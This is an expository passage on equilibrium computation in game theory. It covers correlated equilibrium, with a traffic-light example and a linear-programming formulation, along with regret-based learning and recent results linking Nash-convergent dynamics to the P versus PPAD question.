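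Players can also learn to play zero-sum games by fictitious play, a simple method in which each player chooses a best response to how often the opponent has played each strategy so far. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden note that this method converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in all games.

With three players, the zero-sum condition no longer makes an equilibrium easier to find. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

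### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed a different kind of equilibrium in 1974. A trusted device draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give the example of two drivers approaching an intersection:

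| | Bob stops | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice goes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A traffic light that gives one driver green and the other red, with each driver getting green half the time, is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver's average payoff is 3, compared with 2.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each driver independently goes half the time.

Let SS, SG, GS and GG be the probabilities of the four outcomes, with Alice's action first. If the device tells Alice to stop, obeying is at least as good as going when 4SS + SG ≥ 5SS, which simplifies to SG ≥ SS. The other three conditions are GS ≥ GG, GS ≥ SS and SG ≥ GG. These are all linear, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, even the one with the highest total payoff. In that equilibrium, SS, SG and GS each have probability 1/3, and each driver's average payoff is 10/3.

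A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently. In this game, independence adds the nonlinear condition SS × GG = SG × GS. Correlated equilibria are easier to find because they do not have to satisfy this condition.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem implies that correlated equilibria exist. In 1989, Hart and Schmeidler gave a more direct proof that avoids Brouwer's theorem. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's version uses linear-programming duality and the steady state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A steady state is also a fixed point, but we can find it by solving linear equations.

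With 20 players and two actions each, a distribution has to assign probabilities to more than a million combinations of actions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden avoid listing every probability by mixing a small number of distributions in which the players choose independently. Their algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for many games with short descriptions, including graphical, polymatrix and congestion games. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in all three classes.

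Players can also approach correlated equilibria without a device or a linear program. In a rule due to Hart and Mas-Colell, Alice looks back at the rounds in which she stopped and calculates her regret, which is how much more she would have earned by going. The larger her regret, the more likely she is to switch from stopping to going, and she treats the opposite switch in the same way. If everyone follows this rule, average regret approaches zero. When no player has regret, the record of past play meets the condition for a correlated equilibrium. The record need not approach a Nash equilibrium, because the players' shared history correlates their actions. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

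Roughgarden concludes that correlated equilibrium can be a better concept for prediction than Nash equilibrium. But it generally allows more outcomes, so its predictions are less specific.

### Can players get there eventually?

Even if players cannot find a Nash equilibrium quickly, they might always reach one if they keep adjusting their strategies for long enough. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) study this possibility in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*. A dynamic is a continuous rule for how the players' mixed strategies change over time. It is Nash-convergent if it leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, and locally tractable if a fast algorithm can compute each step. No known dynamic has both properties in every game. PPAD-hardness does not immediately rule one out, because each step could be easy to compute even if reaching equilibrium took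 exponentially many steps.

An earlier theorem, published in 2023, gives a two-player game with three actions each for which no dynamic converges from everywhere to exactly the game's Nash equilibria. But that game is degenerate. Biggar and colleagues show that every nondegenerate game has Nash-convergent dynamics, and that three families of them are probably intractable to compute. The last column of the table gives the consequence if every nondegenerate game had a locally tractable dynamic of that type:

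| Type | How the dynamic works | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, slowing down near any equilibrium | P = PPAD |
| 2 | heads for different equilibria in different regions, with gradual transitions between them | NP = RP |
| 3 | has an easily computed quantity that falls at every step until it reaches equilibrium | CLS = PPAD |

RP is the class of yes/no problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors only on "yes" instances. The proofs work as follows:

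- **Type 1:** A single step reveals a line that passes through an equilibrium. In a two-player game, the conditions for an equilibrium on a given line are quadratic inequalities in one variable, which are easy to solve.
- **Type 2:** Choose a random point and check whether its direction of movement leads straight to an equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, it does. If there are several, it almost certainly doesn't, because the transitions bend the direction slightly. The test therefore tells us whether the equilibrium is unique, which is NP-hard to decide.
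- **Type 3:** The falling quantity serves as a potential, which puts the search for an equilibrium in CLS. Since this search is PPAD-complete, CLS would equal PPAD.

Biggar and colleagues' Impossibility Conjecture states that if every nondegenerate game has a locally tractable dynamic that converges to Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ PPAD, no rule with easily computed steps can lead players to equilibrium in every nondegenerate game, even with unlimited time.

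Biggar and colleagues also explain why the conjecture is hard to prove. In their proofs for the three types, they treat the dynamic as a black box that can be queried about its steps. Suppose a prover tries to find an approximate equilibrium of a game by making polynomially many queries. An adversary with unlimited computing power answers with tiny steps of a standard dynamic, which the prover could have computed alone. If P ≠ PPAD, the prover fails on some games, and the adversary can then produce a truly Nash-convergent dynamic that agrees with every answer. A proof of the full conjecture will therefore probably need more than black-box queries. They could not extend this obstacle to Type 3, where the adversary would also have to reveal the falling quantity. A black-box proof that Type 3 dynamics imply P = PPAD may therefore still be possible.
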